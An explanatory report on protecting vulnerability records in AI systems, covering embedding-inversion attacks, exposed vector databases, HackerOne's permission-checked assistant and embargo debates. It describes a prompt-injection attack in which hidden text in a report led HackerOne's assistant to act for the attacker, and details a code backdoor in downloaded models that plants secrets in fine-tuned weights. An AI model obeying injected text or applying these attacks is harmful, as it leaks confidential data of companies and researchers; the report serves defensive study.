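Embedding a text does not encrypt it. An embedding model uses no secret key, so anyone who runs the same model on the same text gets practically the same numbers. An embedding also has plenty of room for the wording. A token from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes at most 15 bits, so a passage of 32 tokens takes at most 480 bits, while an embedding of 768 four-byte numbers has 24,576. This spare capacity doesn't prove that an embedding keeps the wording, since developers train embedding models to capture meaning, but experiments show that much of it survives.

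### Confirming a guess by searching

An attacker may not need a copy of the store. Suppose the company's assistant hides restricted records from ordinary users but still displays how similar the best match is to their question. Someone with an ordinary account can then test guesses. With the three-number embedding of the sample record used earlier, (0.9, 0.1, 0.4), two guesses might score as follows:

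| Guess | Embedding | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| The invoice service crashes on long numbers | (0.5, 0.7, 0.4) | 0.72 |
| The invoice service doesn't check who owns an invoice | (0.9, 0.1, 0.5) | 0.996 |

A script needs only 500 searches to cover every combination of 20 parts of the product and 25 common types of flaw. A high score doesn't prove that a flaw exists, because a design document about access to invoices, for example, would also score high. But if the company's records follow a template, the attacker can write guesses in the same format and change one field at a time.

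A hash, such as the fingerprints Anthropic publishes for its findings, reveals only whether a guess is exactly right. An embedding also reveals how close the guess is, so an attacker can improve it step by step. Hiding the similarity scores makes this much harder without reducing search quality.

Most attacks on stolen embeddings require the attacker to know which model produced them. Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026), in *Embedding Inference Attack*, found that an attacker can work this out from search results alone, without seeing scores or the order of the results. The attacker runs the same question through several candidate models and compares the documents each one returns with those from the real system, using the Jaccard index,

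J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of documents in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If the system returns documents 1, 2 and 3 and a candidate returns 1, 2 and 4, J is 2/4, and the attacker rules that candidate out. Odd inputs, such as random letters or the instruction "Short answer only", separated the models well. Some of them still worked when the system re-sorted its results with a second model.

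The attack assumes that the documents are public, because the attacker has to run the candidate models on them. It would not work directly on a store of private records, but it might if the store also contains published CVE entries.

### Rebuilding a text from its embedding

Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, automated the search for the original wording. Their attacker has a stolen embedding e, can run texts through the embedding model φ, and looks for the text x that maximises

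cos(φ(x), e).

If the similarity reaches 1, the attacker can be practically sure of having found the original, because different texts rarely have the same embedding. There are far too many possible texts to try them all, so the attack, called vec2text, learns to guess and correct:

1. The attacker computes embeddings for millions of ordinary texts. For five million passages this cost about $35 at 2023 prices.
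2. With these pairs, the attacker trains a language model to write a text from an embedding, which provides the first guess.
3. The attacker computes the embedding of the guess. A second trained model receives the guess, its embedding, the stolen embedding and the difference between the two, and writes a corrected text.
4. The attacker repeats step 3 up to 50 times. In the strongest version, the program follows several candidate texts at once and keeps those whose embeddings are closest to the stolen one.

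One test text was a sentence about a German painter. The first guess had a similarity of 0.85, with the right name but the wrong birthday and town. The second had the right year and profession, the third lacked only a comma, and the fourth matched the original exactly.

The table gives the share of texts that Morris and colleagues recovered word for word. GTR-base is an open embedding model from Google, and the OpenAI model is text-embedding-ada-002.

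| Embedding model and text length | First guess | 50 corrections | 50 corrections, several candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base, 32 tokens | 0% | 40.6% | 92.0% |
| OpenAI, about 32 tokens | 0% | 14.8% | 60.9% |
| OpenAI, about 81 tokens | 0.6% | 3.4% | 8.0% |

Longer texts are harder to recover exactly, partly because the attack has to get more tokens right. If token errors were independent, the 60.9% exact recovery rate for 32 tokens would imply 98.5% accuracy per token, and at that accuracy about 28% of 81-token texts would be recovered exactly. The observed rate is 8% because accuracy per token also falls, to about 97%. The attack still recovered most of the words in the longer texts, with a token-level F-score of 84%.

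The steps to reproduce the invoice flaw are about 30 tokens long, the length at which the attack works best. A thief could use them without recovering the exact wording.

Morris and colleagues also tried the attack on clinical notes, a kind of text absent from its training data. The notes were shortened to 32 tokens and contained invented patient names. The attack recovered 26% of the notes exactly, but 89% of the patients' full names. It did worst on specialised medical terms, and in one note it turned the surname Arntson into Arpson. The name of the company's internal lookup function might likewise come out slightly wrong but still recognisable.

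The basic finding held up when *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) repeated the experiments. It used BLEU, a score from 0 to 100, to measure the overlap in word sequences between each original text and its reconstruction. After one correction, the score was 49.4 for GTR-base, compared with 50.7 in the original study, and 40.8 for the OpenAI model, compared with 44.1.

### Attacks that need less access

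Vec2text, a 2023 attack, depends heavily on access to the embedding model. In one comparison, a version that computed the embedding of each guess recovered 52% of texts exactly after 50 rounds, and one that couldn't do this recovered 4.2%. A company could therefore have hindered the attack by using an embedding model that outsiders can't query. Later attacks have had progressively fewer requirements.

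*Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) presents ZSinvert, which works on any embedding model without separate training for each one. As Raelijohn and colleagues describe it, a language model proposes texts, and the program keeps those whose embeddings are closest to the stolen one. On Enron emails, the leakage rate for sensitive information was above 80% for every embedding model tested, though this is a looser measure than exact recovery.

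*ALGEN* (2025) needs only a few leaked samples, whereas earlier attacks needed between 100,000 and five million. The attacker trains a text generator for their own embedding model, then learns a matrix that converts the victim's embeddings into that model's format. Raelijohn and colleagues also list Zero2Text (2026), which needs no leaked text-embedding pairs and no training in advance. These attacks still need to query the victim's embedding model. TEIA (2024) does not, but it needs a small set of texts with their embeddings.

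*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who has only the stolen embeddings and doesn't know which model produced them. The method, vec2vec, relies on different models arranging texts in similar patterns. For example, if one model places three texts at angles of 10°, 30° and 90° and another places them at 100°, 120° and 180°, the gaps are 20° and 60° in both models. Rotating the first model's angles by 90° therefore gives the second's.

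Real translations between embedding models are more complicated than a rotation, and the attacker doesn't have embeddings of the same texts from both models. Vec2vec trains a neural network, the translator, to convert the stolen embeddings so that a second network can't distinguish them from genuine embeddings of a known model. It also trains the translator to recover the original embedding after translating there and back, and to preserve the similarities between texts.

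The attack needs a lot of embeddings. To measure the quality of the translation, Jha and colleagues checked how often the correct one of 8,192 embeddings was the closest to the translated one. For one pair of models the results were:

| Stolen embeddings available for training | Correct match is the closest |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 50,000 | 81% |
| 100,000 | 85% |
| 1,000,000 | 92% |

The invented company's 20,000 embeddings fall between the two smallest sizes, where the quality changes most, so it is hard to predict whether the attack would work on them.

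The subject of the texts matters too. A translator for the same two models, trained on questions and answers from Wikipedia, found the correct match for only 12% of medical records. Vulnerability records are also specialised, but an attacker would train on the stolen embeddings themselves, which should improve the matching.

After translating the embeddings, Jha and colleagues used ZSinvert to turn them into text. For some pairs of models, OpenAI's GPT-4o judged that the text revealed information about 80% of the emails in a sample of 50. The reconstructions were rough, and an email about an expense report that was ready for approval came back as one about an upcoming expense statement. A similarly rough reconstruction of the sample record might mention invoices and access, which would be enough to show an attacker where to look.

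### Source code

None of these tests used vulnerability records, and nearly all of them used ordinary prose. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, included source code in Python, JavaScript and SQL. They trained vec2text on web passages for three embedding models and tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters, 800 of each kind. The table gives the share recovered exactly, ignoring capitalisation and surrounding spaces.

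| Kind of text | GTR-base | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Mistral mistral-embed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and instructions about health | 14.8% | 47.4% | 31.6% |
| General instructions | 11.1% | 24.5% | 18.5% |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0% | 14.4% | 9.9% |
| Code snippets | 6.0% | 9.8% | 7.0% |

Code seems harder to recover than prose, but Elaasar and Lopes warn against treating this result as a privacy guarantee. Their attack made at most five corrections and followed a single candidate. Following several candidates raised exact recovery from 14.8% to 60.9% for the OpenAI model that Morris and colleagues tested, so a more thorough search would probably recover more code. An attacker interested in code would also train on code.

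Some of the matches may not depend much on the embeddings, because questions about health often follow the same pattern, such as asking for the symptoms of a disease. Elaasar and Lopes did not test how many texts the attack would get right without the correct embedding, and *CTIGuardian* lacked a similar baseline.

The snippets were much shorter than the company's invoice function, which might have several hundred tokens, so an attacker would be unlikely to recover the whole function. The short description stored with it is easier to recover, and it is more useful to the attacker because it names the missing check.

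### Databases open to the internet

Attackers don't need any of these methods when the database is open to anyone and contains the text. The security company UpGuard surveyed 406 open installations of Chroma, a widely used open-source vector database. Judging by their internet addresses, most were in the United States and Europe, with a notable number in India. Most had only rudimentary uses. One held as many as 4,000 collections, which are separately named groups of entries.

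TrendAI Research later identified 2,500 Chroma servers exposed to the internet between September and December 2025, according to FoxxeLabs' *2 Million Hosts Exposed*. Some of these servers may require a password, so the number of open databases has not necessarily risen sixfold.

The newest internet scan for exposed systems, by LeakIX, covers other products, including Qdrant, Weaviate and Milvus. LeakIX's *What We Found Scanning the Internet in 2026* (2026) reports that anyone could search a collection of documents on uranium mining. LeakIX blames organisations that feed documents into AI assistants without considering where the embeddings end up. The same could easily happen to a vulnerability history if a developer loads the bug tracker into a test database and forgets about it.

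### Passwords, private networks and separate stores

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, lists *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* among the ten main risks for applications built on language models. The entry warns that attackers can exploit flaws in how a system generates, stores or retrieves embeddings to inject harmful content, manipulate the model's output or read sensitive information. It recommends using vector stores that take account of permissions and keeping datasets strictly separate.

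OWASP published a new edition of the list on 4 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The security company Invicti notes that the entry moved from eighth place to ninth with its scope unchanged. A vote among practitioners largely determines the order, so the lower rank is weak evidence about the risk to a store of vulnerability records.

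Orca Security, which sells cloud security products, advises companies to turn on authentication and keep the database off the public internet. These are the simplest and most useful protections. They stop strangers who find databases by scanning the internet, and they don't affect search quality.

Authentication can still fail because of flaws in the software around it:

- Milvus offered its complete programming interface without authentication on a port that was open by default, as CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-26190* describes. Anyone who could reach the port could change data and manage credentials. Versions 2.5.27 and 2.6.10 fix the flaw.
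- ThaiCERT's *Critical ChromaDB Vulnerability Could Allow Attackers to Take Over Servers* (2026) describes a flaw that could let attackers run their own code on Chroma servers without logging in.
- AnythingLLM, a program for building AI assistants, gave the key to its Qdrant database to anyone who asked a certain setup page for it. PointGuard AI's *AnythingLLM Exposes Vector Database API Key to Unauthenticated Users* reports no confirmed attacks.

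A private network would have kept outsiders away from the first two of these databases even before the fixes came out. But a private network doesn't restrict the company's own staff, so the assistant also has to check each user's permissions at retrieval, as HackerOne's does.

Keeping a separate store for each project or customer limits the damage when one of these controls fails. The trade publication SC Media describes a shared database in which one corporate client's information appeared in answers to another client. It doesn't name the companies, and the case may be an illustration rather than a real incident.

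If the hypothetical company divided its 20,000 embeddings equally among ten projects, an intruder who got into one store would get 2,000, too few for vec2vec in its current form. An intruder who got into all ten could pool all 20,000 if the company had used the same embedding model for every project.

Separating the store by project makes searches less complete. A developer on one project would no longer find the same missing ownership check in another project's records, and finding recurring mistakes is one of the main reasons to build the store. A sensible compromise is to keep records of unfixed flaws in separate project stores and put records of fixed ones in a shared store.

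### Encryption

Ordinary disk encryption protects the data on a stolen disk or backup without reducing search quality. It does not protect against an intruder who has a login, because the database decrypts the data to search it. Encrypting only the text leaves the embeddings open to the attacks described above.

Some schemes let a server search embeddings without decrypting them. Zhang and colleagues found that an attacker who controls the server can still learn what kinds of records it holds by observing which ones it returns together. Suppose one question returns records 1, 2 and 3, another returns 1, 2 and 4, and a third returns 5, 6 and 7. For each pair of records, the attacker calculates the Jaccard index, which is the number of questions that returned both records divided by the number that returned at least one of them. Records 1 and 2 score 2/2, records 1 and 3 score 1/2, and records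 1 and 5 score 0, so records 1 to 4 probably concern similar subjects. If the attacker knows that record 1 describes a missing access check, the other three probably do too.

When Zhang and colleagues knew the categories of 1% of the records in a collection, they correctly identified the categories of 84.3% of the others for news articles in four categories, 47.0% for medical questions and 27.8% for images in 100 categories. For the invented company, 1% is 50 records. An outside hosting company could get their categories from published CVE entries if the store used CVE numbers as identifiers. It would learn what kinds of mistakes the invented company keeps making, but not the text of any record.

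The attack also worked on Quiver, a vector search system whose encryption adds noise to the embeddings. With weak noise, a search returned about 99% of the 100 closest records. With the strongest setting, it returned between 69% and 77%, but the attack on the news articles was still right 84.2% of the time. A company using that setting would lose about a quarter of the correct search results and gain almost no protection against this attack. Schemes that also hide which records the server returns would prevent the attack, but they need more computation and network traffic.

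A less demanding defence is to multiply every embedding by the same secret rotation matrix. Rotation leaves all angles unchanged, so search works as before, and someone without the matrix can't compare guesses with the stolen embeddings. But an attacker who knows the text behind 768 linearly independent embeddings, 3.8% of the store, could calculate the matrix with ordinary linear algebra. Rotation might stop a casual thief, but not one who can match published records to stored ones.

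### Noise and deletion

A company can also add random noise to the embeddings without encrypting them. Morris and colleagues added a random number, multiplied by a noise level λ, to each of the 768 numbers in a GTR-base embedding. The noise has a length of about λ · √768, or 27.7 · λ, and the embedding has length 1. They measured search quality with NDCG@10, which scores how well the ten best results are ranked, where 1 is perfect. The table gives the average over 16 document collections.

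| Noise level λ | Length of the noise | Search quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.302 |
| 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.302 |
| 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.296 |
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 0.003 |

At a noise level of 0.01, search quality fell by only 2%, while the BLEU score of the reconstructed text fell to 13% of its original value. At 0.1, the noise vector is almost three times as long as the embedding, and search no longer works. The company would have to set the level quite precisely and test it with its own embedding model.

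The good result at 0.01 is probably too optimistic, because the attack was trained on embeddings without noise. Morris and colleagues point out that an attacker could train on noisy ones. They also note that a poor reconstruction may still reveal the general subject, which is often all an attacker needs from a vulnerability record. Noise is worth adding if an outside company hosts the embeddings, but it can't replace access controls.

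Of these measures, only deletion still protects a record if someone breaks into the store. The company has to delete both the text and its embedding, including any copies in backups and test databases. Some databases mark an entry as deleted but erase it later, so the company should check when the data is actually erased.

The company could also keep its 100 unfixed flaws out of the store until it has released the fixes. These are only 2% of the records, but they are the most useful to a thief. The assistant couldn't answer questions about these flaws, so developers would have to look them up in the bug tracker. Searches of the other 4,900 records would work as well as before.

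## HackerOne's assistant: retrieving reports under the user's permissions

HackerOne runs bug bounty programmes, in which companies pay outside researchers for reporting flaws. Its platform holds the vulnerability histories of many companies, and one company's staff should never see another's reports. HackerOne's AI assistant, Hai, answers questions about these reports using a model that was not trained on them. The reports stay on the platform, and when a user asks a question, Hai fetches only those the user has permission to open.

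### How Hai answers a question

In HackerOne's *Hai Security & Trust*, the company follows a request for a summary from start to finish. If the invented company used the platform and the invoice flaw were report 1234, the request would go like this:

1. A developer asks Hai to summarise report 1234.
2. Hai recognises the number and requests the report on the developer's behalf. The request goes through the software that controls access on the rest of the platform, which checks whether this developer may open report 1234.
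3. If the developer has the right, Hai sends the question and the text of the report to a language model. Otherwise the model never receives the report.
4. The model writes the summary and keeps nothing from the exchange.
5. The platform saves the summary and a detailed audit log.

Ordinary software makes the decision in step 2, so no wording of the question can make the model reveal a report the developer is not allowed to open. The filter in *CTIGuardian* was weaker in this respect because a language model judged each question.

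Some questions need more than one report. If the developer asks how the company handled similar flaws in the past, the model calls a tool, a small program that searches old reports by criteria such as date or status. The model reads the results and may call the tool again with a narrower request. The platform checks the developer's permissions at every call.

HackerOne describes using embeddings only for its platform documentation and public material about the company. A thief who copied that vector store would gain little by reconstructing the texts. But related reports are hard to find by number or date alone, and two researchers may describe the same flaw in different words. *We’re Running Hai Insight Agent on Our Own Bug Bounty Program* describes a feature that flags possible duplicates across programmes. A company that used embeddings for such a feature would have to protect a vector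 store of confidential records.

It would also have to decide when to check permissions. Suppose a developer may see 500 of the invented company's 5,000 records, and a search returns the ten closest matches. If the program removes forbidden records after the search, only one of the ten remains on average, assuming the developer's access is unrelated to the question. The developer may also infer from the missing results that restricted records on the subject exist. If the program searches only the 500 permitted records, the developer gets ten results and no sign of the restricted ones.

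Hai uses language models from Anthropic and Amazon through Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for running AI models. HackerOne has changed its description of where the data is processed. In 2023, two of its founders, Abma and Rice, wrote in *Responsible AI at HackerOne* that private vulnerability information never left HackerOne's infrastructure. An updated version of the post (Singh and Prins, 2026) places the processing within the infrastructure of approved partners, and names Amazon and Anthropic. The partners are not allowed to keep the data or train on it. The change may only be more careful wording, but it shows that customers depend on HackerOne's contracts with its suppliers as well as on its own controls.

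### Why HackerOne does not fine-tune on reports

HackerOne says it is hard to keep data private inside a trained or fine-tuned model while also applying detailed permissions. A permission check blocks access to a specific item, such as report 1234. Fine-tuning spreads that report's influence over millions of parameters, which the model uses to answer every user. Since a fine-tuned model may memorise some of its training texts, anyone who can query it may be able to extract a report they could not open on the platform.

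A company could train a separate LoRA adapter for each group of users. If the invented company had ten projects, ten adapters of 17 MB would take up only 170 MB. But a developer who works on two projects needs a model that has learned from both, and ten projects allow 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 combinations. The company could add two adapters together, though the result may not work as well as one adapter trained on both projects' records. Even this method fails if the company restricts access to individual records instead of whole projects.

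HackerOne's argument is therefore strong for a platform that serves many companies. It is weaker for a small company where only the security team uses the model and everyone on that team is allowed to read every record. The main remaining danger in that case is theft of the weights.

### Revoking, deleting, auditing

When a developer leaves the invoice project, an administrator can withdraw their access to its reports, and their next request for them through a system like Hai fails. With a fine-tuned model, the administrator can only withdraw access to the entire model, which doesn't help if the developer has already copied the adapter. Even with retrieval, a summary of the invoice flaw may remain in the developer's conversation history, because the platform saves old answers. The system should check the rights to the underlying reports again before it displays an old answer.

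HackerOne keeps questions and answers under its standard retention policies, so a summary of a report may remain after the report is deleted. A company has to find and delete those copies too, but it can do so without changing the rest of the system. If the company instead fine-tuned a model on its reports and trained a new adapter once a month, a deleted report would stay in the model for another 15 days on average.

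Auditing is easier with retrieval, because the system can log every report it fetches by number. If someone steals a developer's password, the company can list which reports the thief saw, as Mozilla did after the Bugzilla theft. The log has to record every tool call, since one answer may draw on dozens of reports. With a fine-tuned model, the company can log questions and answers, but any answer might contain details from any of the 5,000 records. The company would have to read the answers and work out which records they came from.

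### Which is more useful

Retrieval gives exact and current details, while fine-tuning is meant to teach a model to recognise a type of mistake in code it has never seen.

Retrieval can also reveal recurring mistakes if the system selects the right records. At about 1,000 tokens each, the forty records about missing ownership checks total 40,000 tokens, which a current model can read at once. All 5,000 records would total 5 million tokens, so the system has to select some of them, for example by type of flaw.

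Permission checks make such patterns harder to see. A developer with access to one of ten projects might see only four of the forty records, and four cases may look like coincidence. A model trained on all forty could warn the developer about the shared lookup function, but the warning would draw on records the developer isn't allowed to read. The company can resolve this by having its security team, which can see every record, write a general rule for all developers, such as "check the owner before calling the lookup function".

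Elastic, which makes search software, has used its own history in a similar way. Its bug bounty programme on HackerOne received over 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in the two previous years together. Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* describes an AI agent that sorts the reports for about $2 each. The company calibrated the agent against 3,300 real reports. The agent agreed with human decisions 85% of the time. At that rate, it would have disagreed with a person on about 210 of the 1,390 reports, so it is better suited to deciding what to read first than to closing reports unread.

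HackerOne has published usage figures for Hai. *Secure AI by Design* (Pearson, Russchen and Van Der Velde) reports that more than 500 organisations use it each month and that it has received over 100,000 prompts in total. These figures show that customers find Hai convenient, but not how often its answers are right.

### What the permission check does not prevent

The check has to work in every tool, because if one skipped it, a user could read other companies' reports by changing the number, as in the sample record. HackerOne includes Hai in its own bug bounty programme and invites researchers to look for ways to access other users' and organisations' data, which is a sensible way to find such errors.

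A report can also contain instructions to the model, an attack called prompt injection. The model receives the user's question and the text of the report together, and may follow a command in the report as if it came from the user. Any outside researcher who can submit a report can try this. A team at Cyrex demonstrated the attack on Hai with text that a person reading the report could not see. The assistant acted in the attacker's interest and defended its answers. HackerOne responded by giving Hai further instructions not to trust such input blindly, while Cyrex suggested blocking the special characters that hid the text. Blocking them is more reliable against invisible text because it doesn't depend on the model's judgement, but it wouldn't stop commands in ordinary words.

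The permission check restricts the attacker's instructions to what the person using Hai can see, but for a member of the security team this may include every unfixed flaw reported to the company. To steal the reports, the attacker would also need a way to send them out, for example by making Hai reply to the researcher. By default, Hai needs the user's approval before it sends a message or changes data, which blocks this route as long as users read what they approve.

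According to HackerOne's *Navigating the AI Wave*, Hai agents closed clear cases of spam, duplicates and other unusable reports without waiting for approval between July and September 2026. HackerOne introduced this gradually, after the agents had proved more accurate than its baseline. It had a strong reason to automate these closures, as the platform received 46,947 submissions in March 2026, 76% more than a year earlier, and only about a quarter were valid. However, a wrong closure could hide a real flaw. HackerOne (2026) also reported that confirmed prompt-injection flaws rose 540% in one year across the AI systems its researchers test. It published the figure to launch a product that tests for these flaws, and the increase may partly reflect more AI systems and more people testing them.

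Overly broad permissions are a simpler problem. An intruder who took over one privileged account, as happened at Mozilla, could ask an assistant like Hai to list every severe unfixed flaw, sorted by the damage it could do. The permission check would approve the request because the account is allowed to see those reports. HackerOne's agents may work with the user's permissions or with permissions granted to the agent, and customers can also connect source code and issue trackers. An agent that sorts reports for the whole company needs wide access, so the company should limit that access to what the task requires and cap how many reports one account can fetch in a day.

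The log of Hai's answers can become another vulnerability database. If 50 employees of the invented company each ask ten questions a day on 20 working days a month, and one answer in 20 describes an unfixed flaw, the log gains 500 such answers a month, an average of five for each of the 100 unfixed flaws. If the questions fell on the flaws at random, each flaw would have about a 0.7% chance (0.99⁵⁰⁰) of being missing from that month's log, so the log would describe almost all of them. Deleting logs early would protect the flaws but also destroy the evidence of a break-in, as may have happened at F5. A company can avoid this conflict by deleting the text of the answers after a few weeks and keeping a longer record of who fetched which report and when.

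### The dispute over "proprietary exploit intelligence"

In January 2026 HackerOne launched Agentic PTaaS, a service in which AI agents and human experts test customers' systems for flaws. The launch text, which CIO Influence carried, described the agents as "trained and refined using proprietary exploit intelligence" from years of testing real companies' systems. Researchers wondered whether this intelligence included their reports.

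*ИБ-специалисты заподозрили, что HackerOne использует их отчеты для обучения ИИ* (2026), an article in the Russian security magazine Xakep, collected security researchers' reactions in February. YShahinzadeh, a former HackerOne researcher, hoped that the company had not trained its agents on researchers' reports. Another, AegisTrail, warned that anger and the need to survive may draw researchers to crime when they feel the legal system is against them.

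Kara Sprague, HackerOne's chief executive, replied on LinkedIn that neither the company nor its suppliers on its behalf train generative AI models on researchers' reports or customers' confidential data. She said that HackerOne does not use the reports to fine-tune or otherwise improve models, and that suppliers are not allowed to store the data or use it for their own training. She said Hai was meant to speed up researchers' work and payments, and not to replace researchers, according to SC Media's *HackerOne clarifies AI training stance amid researcher concerns*.

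Two competitors responded by stating their own policies. Stijn Jans, who runs Intigriti, assured researchers that their work belongs to them. Bugcrowd's terms already banned third parties from training AI models on researchers' and customers' data. As Xakep describes it, that ban doesn't cover what Bugcrowd itself may do with the data.

Sprague's denial did not explain what the agents had been "trained and refined" on. HackerOne had used similar wording in 2023, when Abma and Rice wrote that the company did not train its models on customers' private data, but in the same post praised proprietary insight "trained from real-world vulnerability information". According to The CyberSec Guru's *What Happened to HackerOne?*, the company has since explained that its experts write testing methods and criteria based on research, industry standards and experience from the researcher community, and the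 agents apply them. This is plausible, and would mean that the launch text used the word "trained" carelessly. But the company still advertises one product with more than 12 years of real-world vulnerability data, which raises the same question.

Researchers can test Hai's permission boundaries through the bug bounty programme, but this doesn't show what went into a model, which outsiders can't easily check. A researcher could plant a unique string (a canary) in a report and later try to make Hai complete it. If Hai did so without access to the report, the string must have reached the model or some other store, but failure would prove little.

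The promise also has exceptions. HackerOne has for many years used older kinds of machine learning to classify vulnerabilities, and its documentation lists these separately from generative AI. They probably resemble Microsoft's bug classifier, which reveals far less about individual reports than a language model could. The company also promises that if it ever considers training language models on confidential customer data, it will do so only with the customer's permission, but it doesn't mention the permission of the researcher who wrote the report. After the dispute, HackerOne extended its commitment to cover AI agents as well as generative models, in the documentation for its testing agents.

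A larger objection applies even if nobody changes a model's weights. The CyberSec Guru points out that training a language model is only one way to profit from a report, and that a system can also store an earlier decision in a database and retrieve it later. For example, an analyst might close a report with the comment that an invoice number alone doesn't prove a flaw. If the system saves the comment and applies it to the next hundred reports, the first report has changed the system's behaviour much as training would.

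The difference remains important for the security of the records, because the company can restrict, inspect and delete a saved comment. It matters less to researchers who worry about their income. The CyberSec Guru imagines a researcher who earns one bounty for a new technique that an automated system then uses on thousands of applications. Michiel Prins, a co-founder of HackerOne, has suggested paying researchers for such reuse, but the company describes this as a vision for the future. New terms for researchers that took effect on 11 May 2026 govern the rights HackerOne receives over their data to operate and develop its services.

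### Embargoed flaws in hosted models

HackerOne's contracts forbid its suppliers from keeping the data they process. Open-source developers often use public AI services without such a contract, and in April 2026 they discussed the consequences on the public mailing list oss-security. Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for the cloud software OpenStack, started the thread, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026). He worried that AI services train on what users type, so a flaw under embargo could later appear in answers to other users. He was inclined to ban the use of language models for work on embargoed flaws.

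Jacob Bachmeyer replied that developers should use only models that run on their own computers, and should assume that sending a flaw to a cloud service breaks the embargo. If the practice became common, he argued, the services would collect so many unfixed flaws that attackers would target them. An intruder could then read stored conversations directly, which would be a greater danger than training.

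Greg Dahlman was less worried about training, although he noted that most providers collect data from non-enterprise users by default. Flaws reported to the list can stay secret for at most 14 days, far less than it takes to train a new model, and he thought even 90 days was probably too short for training to be the main concern. He considered the tools around the models riskier. For example, the coding assistant Cursor could read files outside the current project without asking, so a developer might accidentally send an embargoed patch to a service.

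Stanley's colleagues estimated that new data takes about six months to reach a public model. His own projects allow an embargo of at most 90 days, which leaves a margin of about three months. The invented company takes five months on average to fix a flaw, so its margin would be one month, and some flaws would still be unfixed when the new model came out. If half of the remaining servers get the update every 30 days, even a flaw fixed after exactly five months would still be open on half of the customers' servers by then. Stanley doubted that the lag would stay so long and was unsure whether providers would reliably keep the promises in their enterprise contracts.

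Bachmeyer saw a bigger risk in other people finding the same flaw with the same model, and thought developers should treat every flaw found by a language model as already public. Clemens Lang of the Linux vendor Red Hat confirmed that independent groups using language models had reported the same flaws during the embargo, and greg k-h was seeing duplicate reports for the Linux kernel within days. But Peter Gutmann had found that Claude gives partly different answers each time he repeats a query, and Dahlman distinguished flaws that a small model finds on a desktop computer from those that cost tens of thousands of dollars to find.

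Repetition makes up for much of this variation. If one run of a model finds a flaw with probability q, the chance that at least one of k independent runs finds it is

1 − (1 − q)^k.

With q = 5%, the probability of finding the flaw is 64% after 20 runs and 92% after 50. Willy Tarreau likewise argued that a determined researcher could run a small model several times. He concluded that embargoes now harm security because users stay exposed while developers wait. He had begun to release fixes quickly, with fewer details in the commit messages.

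Stanley also had a practical reason for ending embargoes. His projects received so many reports that handling them all in private led to accidental leaks, and publishing a report at once let more people help with the fix. ROI AI had reported a dozen flaws to OpenStack. It objected when the project made a serious one public, and would not have reported that flaw had it known this would happen. It thought people were exaggerating the number of duplicates, and that publication helps attackers and puts developers under time pressure. Bachmeyer answered that keeping embargoed flaws secret also has drawbacks. In May, Alan Coopersmith of Oracle listed the Linux kernel and three DNS server projects among those with a similar view to Stanley's.

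Stanley decided to keep embargoes for cases that need them and to remind colleagues to be careful with shared AI services. The hypothetical company has less reason to give up secrecy because outsiders don't have its source code. They can't help fix the code, and they have more trouble finding its flaws with a language model. The company could run a model on its own computers for the 100 unfixed flaws and use a hosted model for the other 4,900 records, under a contract that forbids storing the data or training on it.

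## Private data stolen through a tampered base model, and the checks against it

Running a model on the company's own computers keeps vulnerability records away from outside AI services, but the model usually comes from outside. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, altered the code that accompanies a downloaded model so that the model memorises passwords and keys from the fine-tuning data. The attacker recovers them by querying the fine-tuned model, without access to the machine that trained it.

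### Code that comes with a model

Running a downloaded language model requires its weights and code that uses them to compute. Software libraries contain the code for common designs. For newer designs, the publisher often supplies the code with the weights, and the library runs it if the user allows this. In the widely used Transformers library, the setting that allows it is trust_remote_code.

Li and colleagues found that nearly half of the top 60 text-generation models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for AI models, require this permission. They also cite a study by Siddiq and colleagues, which counted more than 45,000 repositories on five platforms that ship such code. None of the platforms isolates the code from the rest of the user's machine.

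The attack goes as follows:

1. The attacker publishes a model that works normally but has hidden instructions in its code.
2. A company downloads the model and fine-tunes it on private data, on a machine without an internet connection.
3. During training, the hidden instructions search the text for strings that look like secrets. For each one, they add a training example in which the secret is the answer to an artificial question, and they repeat that example many times.
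4. The company deploys the fine-tuned model.
5. The attacker, who knows the form of the artificial questions, asks them one after another and reads the secrets in the answers.

The company controls its data and training scripts, and the attacker sees only the text the finished model writes. The secrets leave the offline machine inside the weights, which the company copies to the server that runs the model.

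The repetition in step 3 is essential. On a set of medical questions, the share of secrets recovered fell from 99.75% to 0% when the hidden code stopped repeating its examples. In experiments by Noor and colleagues, models likewise seldom reproduced details that appeared only a few times in training.

Each answer also includes a short check value calculated from the secret, which lets the attacker tell a real password from one the model made up. In *CTIGuardian*, the researchers could confirm what they had extracted only by comparing it with the original training data, which an attacker would not normally have.

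### How many secrets the attack recovered

Li and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on 6,500 programming tasks, 12,000 medical questions and 14,436 emails to summarise. They planted made-up secrets that accounted for about 0.37% of all tokens, the natural share of sensitive details in the emails. They counted a secret as recovered only if it and its check value were both exactly right.

| Model | Programming | Medical questions | Emails |
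|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 98.38% | 100% | 99.08% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.47% | 99.89% | 100% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 100% | 99.91% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 98.78% | 100% | 100% |

The models performed about as well on their main tasks as they did with ordinary fine-tuning, with scores changing by between −6.0% and +1.8%. An older attack, which tampers with the weights and uses no special code, recovered none of the secrets from the 3B model. It relies on the model continuing a familiar opening, and a random key has no typical opening.

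The code must also find the secrets. In genuine emails, it found 98.88% of the sensitive passages, and 84.12% of the passages it picked out were sensitive. On 18,302 other emails from Enron, the same rules gave 98.86% and 87.92%.

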